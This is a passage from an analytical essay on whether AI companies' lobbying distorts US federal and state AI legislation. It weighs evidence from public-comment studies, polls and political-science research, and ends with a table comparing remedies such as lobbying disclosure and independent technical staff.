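Legislators also need help to understand AI, and much of it comes from companies that they might regulate. ABC News reported that academics and nonprofits were struggling to keep up with the industry. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, said that the main obstacle was access to computing power. Her colleague Max Tegmark said that when academics try to inform Congress, it is like trying to explain something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Tegmark isn't neutral, because he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but Ozdaglar's point about computing power is hard to dispute.

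Companies' advice can improve a law. The August amendments to SB 1047, for example, fixed a flaw in its rule on fine-tuned models that Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out. Safety groups give briefings too. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called such teaching "incredibly powerful" because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote on any bill. This also makes it risky, since a legislator may be less careful with a friendly expert than with someone who is openly asking for a favour. An accurate briefing could still leave out the facts that favour the other side.

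Rival companies can supply some of those facts. When OpenAI supported a liability shield in Illinois, Anthropic explained publicly what was wrong with it. But this works only where companies' interests differ. If every large developer wants to keep a certain kind of test result private, none has a reason to tell legislators how useful those results would be.

Another check is whether critics with nothing to gain also opposed the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed SB 243, for example, and some academics opposed SB 1047. A legislator who changed her mind because of them was not simply giving in to industry. Still, a particular critic's independence is worth checking, because the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed often named researchers as a channel of company influence.

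In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a related worry, that companies gain control of regulation by supplying more technical information than anyone else. They studied public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, where a docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. They removed short comments and copies from mass campaigns, then used language models to find and classify the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

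Businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses, perhaps because businesses leave the formal arguments to them.

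Self-citation was common everywhere. Only 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these citations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses. Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but citations are a rough measure of information. A company that describes its own unpublished tests might cite nothing and still give an agency the facts it most needs. Many of the dockets have not led to a rule, so the team could not measure what effect the comments had. The team also went beyond its data when it called civil society groups "honest brokers" who keep a range of options open, because it didn't record which policies the comments supported, and a group can cite many sources in favour of a single policy.

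Results about agencies may not apply to legislatures either. An agency making a rule must consider the comments it receives, and most agencies publish them, so opponents can answer a company's claims. Even for agencies, the evidence on influence is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Legislators can take advice in private and don't have to respond to it, so we can infer little about what companies' lobbyists tell congressional staff from the low number of citations in the companies' public comments.

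Hidden sponsors make biased information harder to discount. A legislator who receives a petition from small businesses will read it differently if she knows that Google arranged it. But the best-documented cases in the AI dispute, such as the news site Acutus and the influencer campaign about China, are weak evidence of distorted laws, because nobody has identified a legislator who relied on them.

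### Laws weaker than the public says it wants

Polls show broad support for more regulation. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll reported by AP, about eight in ten people in the United States said they were "concerned" or "very concerned" about AI. About three-quarters thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Roughly nine in ten Democrats and six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement.

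Pew's 58% were people worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, which is a concern about the future, while Quinnipiac asked about what the government is doing now. Neither poll measured support for a particular law, and that support can depend heavily on how the pollster describes the law, as the rival polls on SB 1047 showed.

Voters also ranked AI below most other issues in the Blue Rose Research poll. A legislator could reasonably conclude that most voters would welcome an AI law but few would vote against her for failing to pass one.

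Popular policies often fail in Congress anyway. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 policy changes that national polls had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change happened within four years. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

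Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens' views fell almost to zero, at 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The "affluent" households in the study earned only about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, but some journalists concluded that America was an oligarchy.

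Critics have shown that this conclusion is shaky. Bashir (2015) pointed out that middle-income and affluent people want such similar things that their effects are hard to separate in the model. He simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the affluent, and the method still estimated average citizens' influence at practically zero in more than a fifth of the trials.

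*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the rich and the middle class agree about 90% of the time and that the rich win 53% of their disagreements, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* found that even where the two groups' levels of support differ, policy ends up about where it would be if officials followed the middle class and ignored the rich.

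These criticisms mostly concern the comparison between income groups, which matters less for AI because rich donors support both sides. The findings about organised groups are more relevant. Gilens and Page estimated that an average business group had about as much influence as an average mass-membership group, but businesses had more influence in total because about twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Business groups also rarely opposed each other, so the disputes between AI companies are unusual and probably reduce the industry's influence. All the factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so policy depends mostly on other things.

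The gap between the polls and federal law is not enough to show that AI lobbying worked, because Congress ignores majority opinion on many subjects, including ones AI companies have no interest in.

California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws, which is good evidence against the claim that the industry controls legislatures. It is weaker evidence against distortion, because influence can change a bill without stopping it. For example, the ban on risky releases did not survive in California or New York.

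### Judging by each standard

One test of distortion is whether lobbying leaves legislators better or worse informed, and it has done both. Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against SB 1047 found a real flaw in the bill but also exaggerated the risk of prison for start-up founders. The bill's supporters exaggerated too. But nobody has shown that a false claim decided the outcome of any of the main AI laws.

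Information that never reaches legislators is probably a bigger problem, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and can largely choose what to reveal. Some distortion of this kind is likely, and companies have more opportunity to cause it than safety groups do.

Federal law clearly differs from the public preferences reported in polls, but lobbying may account for only a small part of the gap. The ten-year moratorium would have been a much clearer case of lobbying distorting legislation, but the Senate rejected it.

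The executive order of December 2025 is a better candidate for distortion, because it targeted state laws when most people wanted more regulation. However, the claim that Andreessen Horowitz helped to draft it depends on one anonymous source, and an executive order is not legislation. For individual clauses, such as audits or reporting deadlines, there is too little polling to tell which version the public would prefer.

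The public interest is the hardest standard to apply, because the two sides disagree about the size of the danger. Suppose a safety law costs $100 million a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The law is worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least one in 10,000. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 will support the law if it removes at least a tenth of the risk, but someone who thinks it is one in 100,000 will oppose the law even if it removes the risk completely.

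These figures are invented, but they show why one person can see a weakened bill as a distortion and another as a correction. Settling that disagreement would take better evidence about the risks and about how well audits and safety plans reduce them, which no study of lobbying can provide.

### Remedies

Lobbying can distort legislation even though the right to petition protects it, because people can use a right in ways that make laws worse. But the right limits the remedies, since the US Constitution protects lobbying by both Meta and Encode. Rules that give legislators more information are therefore easier to defend in court than rules that limit who may speak to them.

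| Remedy | Better-informed legislators | Closer to public preference | Closer to the public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller lobbying disclosure | Some help, if opponents can reply before a vote | Some help, if voters learn who asked for a change | Indirect |
| Independent technical staff | Most help | Little effect | Some help, through better estimates of risk and cost |
| Naming the sponsors of paid influencers | Little effect | Some help | Little effect |

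The most useful disclosure would cover what lobbyists ask for, not just how much they spend. Colorado records lobbyists' positions on bills. A legislature could go further and publish the wording they submit, with the date. That would probably have settled who wrote the common draft behind the 2026 chatbot bills, and it would give opponents a chance to answer a bad argument in time. Lobbyists could still avoid the rule by making requests over the phone.

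Donor disclosure is harder to get right. It would expose hidden funding on both sides, but it could also make small groups easier to intimidate. OpenAI's subpoenas have made that worry more concrete.

Independent technical staff would do more to reduce legislators' dependence on industry. Congress had such staff at the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. On Hall and Deardorff's theory, they would help both by supplying facts and by doing work that a lobbyist might otherwise offer to do. The benefit could be greatest in states like Vermont, where legislators have other jobs.

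Besides expertise, the staff would need computing power and access to the models, or they would have to rely on the companies' descriptions. Laws like SB 53 would give them company disclosures to check. Public funding would also avoid the suspicion that surrounded Horizon's fellows.

Neither disclosure nor better staff would stop donors from getting meetings with more senior people. Publishing officials' calendars, as the European Commission does for meetings with lobbyists, would at least show how often donors get these meetings. Limits on donations would address the cause more directly, but the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allows independent groups to spend unlimited sums on elections.

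Rules on paid influencers would mainly protect public opinion, which matters because comparing legislation with public preferences can't reveal influence that changes the preferences themselves. If a hidden campaign persuaded most voters that AI safety rules would hand victory to China, a legislature that then rejected those rules would appear to be following the public. Any rule on influencers would have to require disclosure of the client's name, which Melissa Strahle's advertising label left out. It would also have to cover agencies like Urban Legend, which can report their clients more easily than a regulator can trace those clients post by post.
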